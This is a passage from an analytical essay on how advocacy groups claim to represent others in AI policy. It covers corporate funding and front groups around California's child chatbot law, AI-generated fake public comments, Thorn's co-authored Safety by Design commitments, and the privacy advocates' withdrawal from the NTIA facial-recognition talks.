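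The critics' better argument is that a seat on a decision-making body gives an advocate influence over the outcome as well as a chance to argue. Suppose the villagers set up a committee to decide whether to repair the dam, drain it or move the village, and they give the hiker a vote and ask him to write the first draft. An engineer can confirm the crack, but the people who live there should decide how much flood risk to accept in return for water in the fields, and the hiker has no special standing on that question.

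A safety organization on a government committee might see plans before the public does, help write the rules and agree to compromises. Its funding then matters, because a donor can't change whether a danger is real but may influence which remedy the organization recommends. It also matters who is missing from the committee. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had 1,386 signatures, with three other letters from 2026, including the MAP-AI letter on human rights. All four called for independent oversight, but the letters had different priorities and relatively few people had signed more than one. A committee that gave its only outside seat to a safety group would hear just one of these views.

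Officials can handle the two kinds of claim separately. If a safety group says a planned system has a 2% chance of escaping human control, they can ask other experts to check the figure, and they should take it seriously whoever it came from. If the group says humanity would never accept a 2% chance, they should ask how it knows. Quinnipiac's 86% is partial evidence, since it suggests Americans would accept slower progress in exchange for safety standards. But the poll didn't measure how much slower, or what level of risk they would accept, and nobody has put that question to most of the world.

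## Funding, independence and front groups

Few organizations that speak for others get most of their money from the people they speak for. Small children, for example, have no money to give, and people living in 2200 can't donate. Someone else pays the staff, so anyone who hears from the organization has to judge how that funding affects its advice.

A group may receive money from a funder, depend on that funder, take orders from it, or hide the funding, and each of these affects the group's claim to speak for others differently. People often ignore these differences and treat any grant from a company as proof that a group has given up its independence.

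Suppose the carers' charity that advised on medicine doses has a budget of $2 million a year, and the AI company gives it $100,000 to train helpline volunteers. Without the grant, the charity would train fewer volunteers. It can still speak for carers about as well as before, provided the carers know about the grant.

If the company gives $1.4 million instead, the charity depends on that money. Staff could lose their jobs after a public quarrel, as could happen at the American Federation of Teachers and its company-funded academy. Carers may still elect the board, so the charity keeps its authorization, but the company can punish it much more severely than carers can. The charity's agreement with the company is therefore weak evidence of what carers want, but officials should pay close attention when it disagrees, because it has risked its survival to do so.

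Control goes further, because the funder decides what the group says. If the company appoints the charity's board or approves every submission, whatever the charity says about carers is the company's claim. A controlled body can still be open about who controls it, as a corporate foundation is when it carries the company's name. Such a foundation can do useful work as long as officials don't count it as an outside voice.

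Hiding a funder harms the audience even if the money doesn't influence the group. A small secret grant might not change the advice a carers' charity gives, but officials can't take into account a grant they don't know about, and carers can't object to it. A front group looks independent, but a hidden sponsor controls it.

### Two ballot measures become one

California had a fight over these issues in 2026. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support. According to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom thought the bill might ban these chatbots for minors entirely.

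Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families and campaigns on children's technology, sponsored the bill. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it blamed the bill's failure on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lobbyists for OpenAI had worked against the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Tech companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months fighting that year's chatbot bills, by an advocacy group's count cited in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

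Californians can also pass laws by popular vote if a measure's backers collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media filed a measure to enact what the veto had blocked, and OpenAI filed a competing one. On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure and that OpenAI supported it. The measure would have required companies to identify which users were children, stop chatbots from simulating romance with them, give parents controls, and submit to independent audits. The state attorney general would have enforced it.

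Each side gave KQED its reasons. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered to the company's "societal license to be able to operate". James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, pointed to polls showing that voters of every party wanted stronger protection, and said he would use whatever route got that protection into law. He also didn't want to confuse voters with rival measures. That concern was reasonable, because a rich opponent can defeat a measure by putting a similar one on the same ballot.

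The deal was public, and other child-safety campaigners objected to its terms and how it was negotiated, not to hidden funding. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) complained that Steyer had negotiated alone, without the groups that had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media for the vetoed bill. The article also reports a letter in which CITED and Tech Oversight California argued that the measure covered only "severe harms" and so would shield companies from liability for children's mental distress. Bennett also worried that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Common Sense Media didn't address these points directly, but replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law of its kind.

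On Salkin's view of concessions, Common Sense Media could commit itself to the compromise but could not commit the other groups or parents. Settling on their behalf without authority is a fault in a representative, but it doesn't make Common Sense Media a front group.

### Where OpenAI's name appeared

The front-group accusation concerns a separate body, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, published an investigation of it on 1 April. The fullest summary of that reporting is Zukas (2026), *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, a post on a software company's blog. Three OpenAI lawyers set up the coalition as a political action committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. The Standard described OpenAI as the coalition's only funder, and the company had pledged $10 million to promote the measure,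 according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

How much an outsider could learn about OpenAI's part depended on where they looked.

| Place | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Joint announcement, 9 January | OpenAI named as a backer of the ballot measure |
| State filing, signed 22 January | OpenAI named as a sponsor in the committee's own title |
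| Emails to child-safety groups, February | "Sponsored by Common Sense", with OpenAI only in the fine print of an attached flyer |
| Emails to child-safety groups, March | No mention, and no fine print |
| Coalition website | No mention on the home page or the membership page |

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) is a form on which a limited liability company reports its owners to California. An OpenAI vice president signed it. It mainly serves to trace the money behind the company, so most of it covers OpenAI's corporate structure, including a holding company with a 99% stake. The coalition appears as a single entry, "sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety A", which the form cuts off mid-name.

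OpenAI seems to have done what the state required, and a campaign-finance reporter could have found the sponsor in minutes. But the people who needed to know were running small charities, and they had no reason to search a state database because they had just received an email that told them Common Sense Media was the sponsor. Even journalists could get the relationship wrong. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* records that NBC Bay Area reported OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the group had existed before the company got involved.

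The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organizations. Two resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third heard about it only when the Standard called. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and declined to join. He didn't want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children", according to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. An unnamed non-profit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not call them lies.

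OpenAI didn't respond to Gizmodo's questions about the coalition, so any defense of the company has to rest on the public record. Its support for the ballot measure had been in the news since January, and the Standard called the policy principles that the coalition asked groups to endorse in March "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Some of the members that stayed may have known about OpenAI's involvement all along and not minded.

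These points reduce the harm but don't answer the main objection. A legislator who sees 14 names on a list will assume that all 14 organizations considered both the request and who was making it, but at least three weren't in a position to consider who was making it. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, said the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". His description seems fair for the groups on the mailing list, though the coalition was never hidden from the state.

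Critics also saw a private motive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a company that sells age verification. The evidence for this is weaker. Common Sense Media also wanted age checks, and the law California eventually passed relies mainly on a signal that parents set up on a child's device, so it should do little to increase sales of biometric checks.

### From the ballot to the legislature

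The measure never reached the voters. After Common Sense Media met with critics in February, the measure's backers put it on hold and turned to the legislature instead. In mid-March a coalition of child-safety, civil-society and technology groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure entirely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed, quotes the letter's main argument: "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations that they linked to ChatGPT.

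The replacement, SB 1119, built on the ballot measure's framework, but legislators wrote it in public hearings where anyone could object. By 1 July its supporters included CITED, Common Sense Media and the youth-led group Encode. Children Now, another supporter, told the committee that the ballot measure had "contained numerous loopholes". Neither OpenAI nor its coalition was listed as a supporter or opponent that day.

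On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in strong support of the bill. The company said the bill built on safety measures it had long backed, including the ballot measure, and praised it for keeping useful AI tools open to teenagers. The Senate voted for the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), and CalMatters noted OpenAI's support in its report on the signing.

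The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. Under the ballot measure, only the attorney general would have enforced the rules, and EPIC complained that it limited families' ability to sue. The new law lets families sue over several kinds of violation, such as a failure to refer a child to crisis services. OpenAI didn't list that right among the provisions it supports in its letter, though it didn't say the list was complete.

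OpenAI ended up backing a stronger law than the one it had helped propose. Perhaps it had wanted firm rules all along and preferred a single settled standard. It may also have seen that the bill, which the Senate had already passed unanimously, would become law anyway, and that opposing a law named after a teenager who had died would look terrible. The groups that refused the January compromise got more for children than it offered, which is a practical argument against letting one organization settle on behalf of everyone.

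### Donors on every side

OpenAI's critics also need funders, and much of the money for AI safety work comes from a few wealthy people. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Center for AI Safety, among many others. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2021, the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

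A foundation usually has less to gain from a particular rule than a company that has to follow it. But a whole field can come to depend on one foundation. If ten safety groups each get most of their budget from the same foundation, ten signatures on a letter may reflect fewer than ten independent judgments, even if every group discloses its grants. The groups may also hesitate to criticize the foundation's priorities.

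OpenAI has demanded to know who funds its critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI business. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind groups that opposed its corporate restructuring. The question was legitimate, because a public-interest campaign secretly run by a competitor would also be a front group. Encode and The Midas Project, a watchdog, both said Musk didn't fund them.

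The subpoenas went well beyond funding, however. According to Encode's general counsel, OpenAI also asked for the group's private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. A small charity has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, and its allies may become more careful about what they write to it. Some supporters also have good reasons to keep their names private. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over its list of members, who risked losing their jobs or being attacked. A donor who provides most of a group's budget has a much weaker claim to secrecy than a member who pays $20 a year.

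AI companies and their leaders also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light regulation, has received more than $140 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026. Leading the Future works through committees called American Mission and Think Big, and the committees allied with Public First Action are called Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. These groups mostly don't claim to represent anyone, but a voter who saw an advertisement from any of the four committees could easily not realize that it had to do with AI.

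Some corporate funding comes with better protection for researchers' independence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced a $2 million pledge to a network of researchers who study AI's effects on children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings. OpenAI could still have some influence over which questions get studied, because its money supports tools for measuring risks, and researchers will probably learn most about the risks they have tools for.

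Grants from two organisations don't always come from independent funders, either. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, also gives money away. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site run by critics, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A charity that got half its budget from the company and half from the foundation would not have spread its risk much, because nearly the same people could end both grants.

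Industry associations raise this problem when they speak for small firms. The App Association calls itself a voice for small app developers. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple supplied more than half of its funding, and the association confirmed this. It had lobbied against a bill that would have loosened Apple's control of the App Store, although many small developers resent the commission Apple charges there. Some developers prefer a tightly run store, so the association may have had real support, but Apple's share of its budget makes it hard to rely on the association's word for this.

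The American Innovators Network opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, arguing that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost startups disproportionately. The committee's analysis describes the group as representing startups and developers and doesn't mention its funders. Legislators could test the group's argument about costs without knowing who funds it, but they would need to know that before treating the group as the voice of startups.

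### Comments from people who never wrote them

A front group usually has some real supporters, even if they don't know whom they are supporting, but supporters can also be invented.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and in 2021 New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

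Broadband companies paid for a campaign in favor of repealing net neutrality rules, which spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5 million comments and half a million letters to Congress. The campaign hired marketing firms to find supporters, typically by offering gift cards or entry into a prize draw. Most of the firms didn't look for supporters and instead attached the comments to names and addresses they already had. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about this. Three of the marketing firms paid a total of $4.4 million in penalties. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used software to send more than 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

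The number of these comments mostly reflected a marketing budget and one student's programming skills, not public opinion. A false name does less harm to an argument about internet prices than to personal testimony, such as a mother's account of what a chatbot told her son, which has no value as evidence if the mother doesn't exist.

Investigators could often spot the fake comments from 2017 because thousands of them shared the same wording. AI removes that clue by writing each letter differently. In 2025 an air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments against its plan to phase out gas-burning home appliances, and its board rejected the plan. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders,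 at least three said they hadn't written. The sample was too small to estimate how many comments were fake, and plenty of people would willingly sign a letter that AI had drafted for them.

Foreign governments and companies could do the same. *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (Viviani, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI accused a Chinese technology company of using ChatGPT to manipulate American opinion. That campaign targeted the public rather than a consultation, but the same tool can produce large numbers of consultation comments. An AI company that invites the whole world to comment on its model's rules is an easy target, and it would be wise to telephone a sample of the commenters before presenting their comments as the public's views.

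### Two questions for a funded group

Officials rarely have time to investigate every group they hear from, but they can learn a lot by asking whether a group's position would change if its funder's did, and whether the group has ever opposed its funder on an important issue.

Nobody can observe the answer to the first question directly, but how a group behaves when its funder changes position is evidence. OpenAI fought a chatbot bill in 2025, backed a ballot measure in January 2026, and then sought a law from the legislature instead. The coalition switched from the ballot measure to the legislature along with it, and has no known record of disagreeing with the company. Common Sense Media made the same switch, but it had sponsored the bill that OpenAI lobbied against. When Newsom signed a milder chatbot law in 2025, Steyer called it "basically a Nothing Burger". It would be hard to argue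 that Common Sense Media's views come from OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute does fairly well too. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and it has since given his company xAI low grades in its published safety ratings of AI developers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the teachers' union's training academy, and the union could answer the second question by naming one of their products that it had advised schools not to buy. Officials could ask the same question of any charity that takes an AI company's money while negotiating voluntary child-safety commitments with it.

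The test can be unfair to groups that sincerely agree with their funders. A donor who wants a ban on superintelligence will look for organizations that already want one, and those organizations may never have a reason to oppose the donor. Their records then look the same as those of groups that sold their opinions. A group's statements from before the grant can help distinguish the two cases. If it already held the same view, the funder probably didn't create that view.

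A funder that supports one group and not another decides which of them can afford a full-time lobbyist. Suppose one parents' group wants age checks on chatbots, another thinks the checks would invade teenagers' privacy, and an AI company funds only the first. Both groups are sincere, but the legislature will hear far more about age checks than about privacy. Questioning the funded group won't reveal this, so someone has to seek out the other parents.

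## Child-safety organizations as co-authors of industry commitments

Some advocacy groups help AI companies write the rules the companies promise to follow. The best-documented case concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images and videos of children, which people can now make with AI. In 2024 two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, published a paper with several technology companies on preventing this use of AI. Thorn builds software that detects CSAM, and All Tech Is Human tries to strengthen the field of responsible technology.

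A group co-authors a commitment when it writes the text with the companies and is named as an author. An endorser only approves a text that someone else has finished. A paid adviser supplies expertise, and the company decides what to do with it. In a negotiation, such as the one between Common Sense Media and OpenAI over California's ballot measure, the public can compare the result with each side's original demands. Co-authors publish a single text, so outsiders can't see what the non-profits asked for and didn't get.

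Thorn's main contribution to the companies is expertise. For example, it keeps a list of digital fingerprints of AI models known to produce CSAM, which the image-generation platform Invoke uses to block uploads of models built for that purpose. The list would be just as useful if Thorn represented nobody. Thorn also contributes its reputation, since a parent who distrusts an AI company may trust a promise that a child-protection charity helped to write.

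A child-safety group that co-authors industry commitments can also seem to consent on children's behalf. Thorn can't do that because no child authorized it to. But a legislator who hears that child-safety groups wrote the rules may conclude that children's representatives are satisfied and that no law is needed.

### What the companies promised

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) lists seven companies as co-authors. Ten companies accepted its principles in April 2024. Six were large American developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic), and the others were Mistral AI, Stability AI, Civitai and Metaphysic. Invoke joined in July, according to Thorn (2024). Most of the largest AI companies signed a text they hadn't co-authored. Two of the co-authors, Hugging Face and Inflection, aren't among the signatories.

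The principles cover three stages of a model's life. In October 2025, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) listed remaining gaps across the industry.

| Stage | Main promises | Gaps in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a model | Keep CSAM out of training data, test whether the model can produce it, make AI images identifiable | Filters for adult content can miss CSAM, and almost no openly released models mark their images reliably |
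| Releasing it | Block and report abuse, assess models before hosting them | Sites that host other people's models don't consistently check them first |
| Maintaining it | Remove tools that "nudify" pictures of children, fund research, fight CSAM on the company's platforms | Search engines don't consistently remove such tools, and AI agents lack meaningful safeguards against use in sexual extortion |

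Some of the promises are loosely worded. The one about identifying AI images suggests solutions "such as considering incorporating watermarking", which a company could arguably do without adopting watermarking. Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate".

The companies also promised to publish their progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report every three months (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*), but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic reported that often.

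*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first report on all 11 companies, came out in October 2025. Portnoff and Simpson work for Thorn and relied on what the companies told them, without auditing it. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own reports. Thorn listed a company's unfinished work only if the company agreed, and only Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral did. So the report has no such list for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, whose products reach far more people.

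### What they did

Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, said it had detected more than 338,000 prompts seeking sexual material involving children and taken down 282 models. Anthropic said it had found and reported 859 cases of users uploading child sexual abuse material. Google said it had evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in child-safety tests in 2024.

But Civitai still didn't test new models before hosting them, a gap Thorn had pointed out in July 2024. That October, Civitai reported no progress and said it had other priorities, according to Thorn (2025). Mistral said it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before adding child-safety information to its model documentation. This suggests the law influenced its timetable more than the pledge did.

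A company can keep a commitment and still cause problems, as Amazon did. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said it scanned public web data for known child sexual abuse material as part of its commitment on training data. In 2025 it found 1,098,047 possible cases, removed them before training its models, and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. NCMEC says it received 1.5 million AI-related reports that year, and that the 1.1 million from Amazon "contained no actionable information".

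In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* reported that Amazon hadn't told child-safety officials where the material came from. A writer at Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school, understood the report to mean that every case matched a known image of a real victim. Amazon later had people review the material and found that 99.6% of the cases were false alarms and 4,376 were child sexual abuse material. Amazon says it has since improved its detection.

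Thorn included "hundreds of thousands" of reports to NCMEC among the initiative's "real wins". It isn't clear how many of those came from Amazon, and the number of reports doesn't show whether they helped anyone find a child.

### Why write rules with companies?

One argument for co-authorship is speed. The pledge covered most of the leading American AI companies within a few months, which no legislature had managed. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count of 45 US states that had passed laws on AI-generated or edited CSAM by August 2025, more than half of them in 2024 and 2025. But those laws are mainly for prosecuting people who make or share the images and don't tell a company how to clean its training data.

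Co-authors also get technical access. Meta told Thorn that American law forbids making CSAM even to test a safety system, so companies can't directly check whether their models will produce it. Companies need people who know how offenders work and how to test models lawfully, and they'll probably be more open with a partner than with a critic.

The most important argument for letting child-safety organizations speak for children is that nearly everyone agrees about the harm. Nobody needs to poll children to know that they don't want strangers making sexual images of them, so these organizations are much less likely to misrepresent children on this issue than on most questions about AI.

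People still disagree about how to prevent the harm. In Thorn's survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, about a quarter reported some kind of online sexual interaction in 2025 (*AI, emerging harms, and online safety*, 2026). Some described exploration with people they knew and trusted, and others described threats or coercion. Teenagers might reasonably want a say in when a company reports them and who sees the report.

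### What the critics can say

The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. The paper mentions outside audits only as a "further opportunity". Civitai could report no progress for three months and remain a signatory.

The paper also calls for a "victim-centered" approach, but none of its listed authors or reviewers represents an organization of survivors or young people. The reviewers include child-protection hotlines, lawyers, academics and Australia's online safety regulator. The list may be incomplete, and some of the people on it may be survivors. But adult survivors can run organizations and comment on drafts, so leaving them out is harder to excuse than leaving out small children.

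Thorn also sells detection software and consulting to AI companies. Its sales guide *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) recommends hiring Thorn partly because its team "convened the world's top AI companies" to develop the principles. OpenAI uses Thorn's software to check what users upload and what its models produce. At an OpenAI event in October 2026, Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, described AI detection as essential but not sufficient (De Guzman, 2026, *OpenAI Forum*).

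Thorn sells software, which gives it a reason to recommend its own products and to be lenient with customers. Mistral reported that it had checked all its training data for CSAM. Thorn added a note that the check used a general filter for sexual content, which can miss CSAM. The note seems right and useful. But Mistral had stopped using Thorn's software, and readers can't tell whether Thorn would have been as strict with OpenAI, which didn't take part in that analysis.

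### How Thorn answers

Thorn answers the complaint about enforcement by saying that the pledge is only a first step. Its strategy is to publish progress reports so that the public can pressure companies, to turn the principles into technical standards that auditors can use, and to advise lawmakers.

Thorn says it later helped get two requirements into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: companies must document how they remove CSAM from training data, and must treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Other groups contributed too, but Thorn's account is good evidence that a group can help write a voluntary text and still seek binding rules. Thorn also wrote a safety protocol with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The engineering association IEEE has a project to turn the principles into a recommended practice, which companies could still ignore.

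Thorn's accountability strategy doesn't address its sales, but Thorn's defenders could point out that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported its work on the initiative, so the money didn't have to come from the signatories. They could add that the paper recommends other companies' products for some tasks, and that Mistral remained a signatory after it stopped using Thorn's software.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own tool for detecting CSAM in November 2026. The tool is free for approved organizations and gives companies a new alternative. If it works well, Thorn's advice to smaller companies about it will be a fair test of Thorn's independence.

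### Criticism from outside

OpenAI's 2026 policy paper, the Child Safety Blueprint, has three priorities. States should make sure their laws cover AI-generated CSAM and attempts to make it, and companies should send investigators more useful reports and build safeguards into their models. OpenAI also wants states to protect companies from liability for good-faith efforts to detect, report and test for CSAM, but not from liability for negligence.

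OpenAI says in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* that the blueprint "incorporates feedback" from Thorn, NCMEC and the Attorney General Alliance, which makes them advisers rather than co-authors. NCMEC's president and two attorneys general also gave statements of support. The attorneys general added that any voluntary framework depends on the industry's "willingness" to be held accountable. They co-chair the Alliance's AI task force, with OpenAI as industry co-chair, so their support isn't entirely independent.

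Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that had refused to join OpenAI's California coalition, responded with a press release, *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, said the company was offering "only half-measures" to quiet public anger. He listed harms that the blueprint doesn't address, including romantic or sexual roleplay between children and chatbots, unhealthy attachment, suicide and violence. He told OpenAI to stop standing in the way of state bills that would hold it accountable.

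The blueprint is mainly about criminals who misuse AI, while most of Fairplay's list is about how a chatbot can harm a child who uses it as the company intended. AI companies don't want criminals making CSAM with their products, so they have good reason to work with charities on preventing it. Companies have more to lose from rules about emotional attachment, which could make their products less popular or help families sue. Co-authored commitments will therefore tend to cover the harms that companies and charities already agree on. Even if each text is good, together they could leave out the harms for which the companies are most to blame.

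The press release has weaknesses too. It doesn't discuss any of the blueprint's recommendations, some of which would probably help investigators. OpenAI could reply that a paper about sexual exploitation needn't cover suicide, though in that case "Child Safety Blueprint" is a misleading name.

Children didn't authorize Fairplay either, but Fairplay was only criticizing. A critic needs less authority than a co-author, because a co-author's name on a text suggests that its promises are acceptable.

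### When a co-author can claim to act for children

Even a child-safety organization that is a good co-author can't claim that children agreed to the commitments. It can claim at most to work for their benefit, and several conditions would make that claim credible.

The group should consult the people closest to the children's position who can speak for themselves, especially adult survivors and teenagers, before the text is final. It should then publish what they said and which suggestions the companies rejected. Thorn's survey is a useful start, but it asked young people what has happened to them online, not what AI companies should promise.

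A child-safety organization that co-writes industry commitments should treat them as a minimum and remain free to support stricter laws. Nobody has authorized it to make concessions on children's behalf, so it shouldn't promise to oppose or stay out of a bill in return for a company's signature. Thorn's work on the EU code counts in its favor on this point.

Thorn could supply the expertise for an audit, but an organization that doesn't sell to the companies should choose what to test, check the results and publish the findings. Before legislators rely on Thorn's advice, Thorn should tell them which signatories are its customers and how much they pay.

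Finally, the group needs some way to penalize a company that breaks its promises, because the children can't. Thorn could start by requiring the list of unfinished work from every signatory and removing any company that refuses. Some companies might leave, and Thorn might lose some of them as customers. But if it can't afford to remove a company, parents shouldn't treat that company's signature as a sign that its products are safe.

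## Participation-washing and the decision to leave

A group whose advice AI companies ignore can leave the process and withdraw its name. Few outside groups have a stronger response, since they can't block the companies' decisions. Leaving makes most sense when the process could never have changed those decisions.

### Washing, failing and losing

Participation-washing means using a consultation to make a decision look accepted when the people consulted could not change it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned AI researchers about it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) because other fields had already seen it. Development agencies had used "participation" to overcome local resistance to their projects. Where cities require workshops before they approve a building, the experts sometimes hold the workshop and then ignore its results.

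Sloane and colleagues distinguish three activities that are called participation. In the first, people do unpaid work for AI systems, often without knowing it, for example when they pick out photos to prove they aren't robots. In the second, designers consult people in short, occasional projects. The third happens only occasionally. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarizes it as designers and communities working together for years, on terms that let the community help decide whether to build the system at all. Nearly all AI value processes are consultations. Consulting people isn't participation-washing in itself, but it can easily become that because the organizer controls both the question and the answer.

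Suppose a company makes software that scores people who apply to rent a flat. It asks a tenants' union whether the score should count evictions from more than five years ago. The union says no, and the company counts them anyway.

Keeping old evictions in the score against the union's advice is participation-washing if the company had already promised landlords those records. It is a sincere failure if the staff wanted the advice but asked for it two weeks before the launch, too late to rebuild the score. The union has lost a fair argument, though it might still think the rule unjust, if the staff tested the score with and without old evictions, found that they do predict unpaid rent, and sent the union the results with their reasons.

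The union can't see the company's motives, so it has to rely on signs, all of which can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What the union can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the agenda in advance | Some options are illegal or too expensive | A list of what is still open, before the first meeting |
| Nobody replies in writing | Too few staff | Reasons for each proposal the company rejects |
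| No text changes | The company had better arguments | Drafts from before and after the consultation |
| The company uses the union's name in publicity | The union agreed to it | Approval of any sentence that names it |

Unchanged text is the weakest sign of participation-washing, because people often lose fair arguments. The strongest sign is publicity that mentions the union's participation but not its objection, since that is how a company benefits from the practice.

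A government can enter a consultation with a preference without having fixed the agenda. The UK government consulted on AI and copyright while openly favoring an option that would have let developers train on published work unless its owners opted out. It received over 11,500 responses and by March 2026 no longer had a preferred option, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Artists didn't get a new law, but the consultation evidently could change the government's mind.

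### The facial-recognition talks

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write rules for the commercial use of facial recognition. The goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct", according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*.

Sixteen months later, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published their joint statement (EFF, 2015). The nine signatories included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Consumer Federation of America and Common Sense Media. One signatory, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, listed his affiliation only for identification.

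The consumer groups left the facial recognition talks over consent. According to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*, Bedoya said the advocates first proposed that companies generally ask permission before using facial recognition on someone, with exceptions, and then offered a narrower rule. Industry members agreed to neither. They wouldn't even accept that a company people had never heard of should need permission to identify them by name as they walked down a public street. EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already required permission by law. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, attributed the failure to companies having "no incentive" to agree to limits on their own business.

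Bedoya also told CIO that most leading companies turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it, so the industry associations were defending a weaker standard than their own members followed (*Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*).

NTIA replied that it was disappointed, that the privacy advocates had contributed a lot, and that many participants wanted to carry on. The trade group NetChoice thought those who remained could still agree on transparency, notice, data security and users' control over who else received their data, according to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015).

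NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, agreed a year after advocacy groups left the talks, "encouraged" companies to publish their policies, put up notices and let people control some sharing with outside firms. On consent, it encouraged companies only to consider whether enrollment was voluntary or involuntary. The planned enforceable code had become a set of general guidelines. NTIA called it the first nationwide guidance on the subject, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. Most of the groups that had left said the result proved them right, in a joint statement reproduced in the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016).

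The advocates were probably right that staying would not win them consent, since industry had refused it for 16 months while they took part. But they might have won a smaller point, on deletion, if they had stayed. The December 2014 agenda included how to withdraw someone's facial data from a database. The final text doesn't encourage companies to offer deletion, and the groups complained about this.

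### The Partnership on AI

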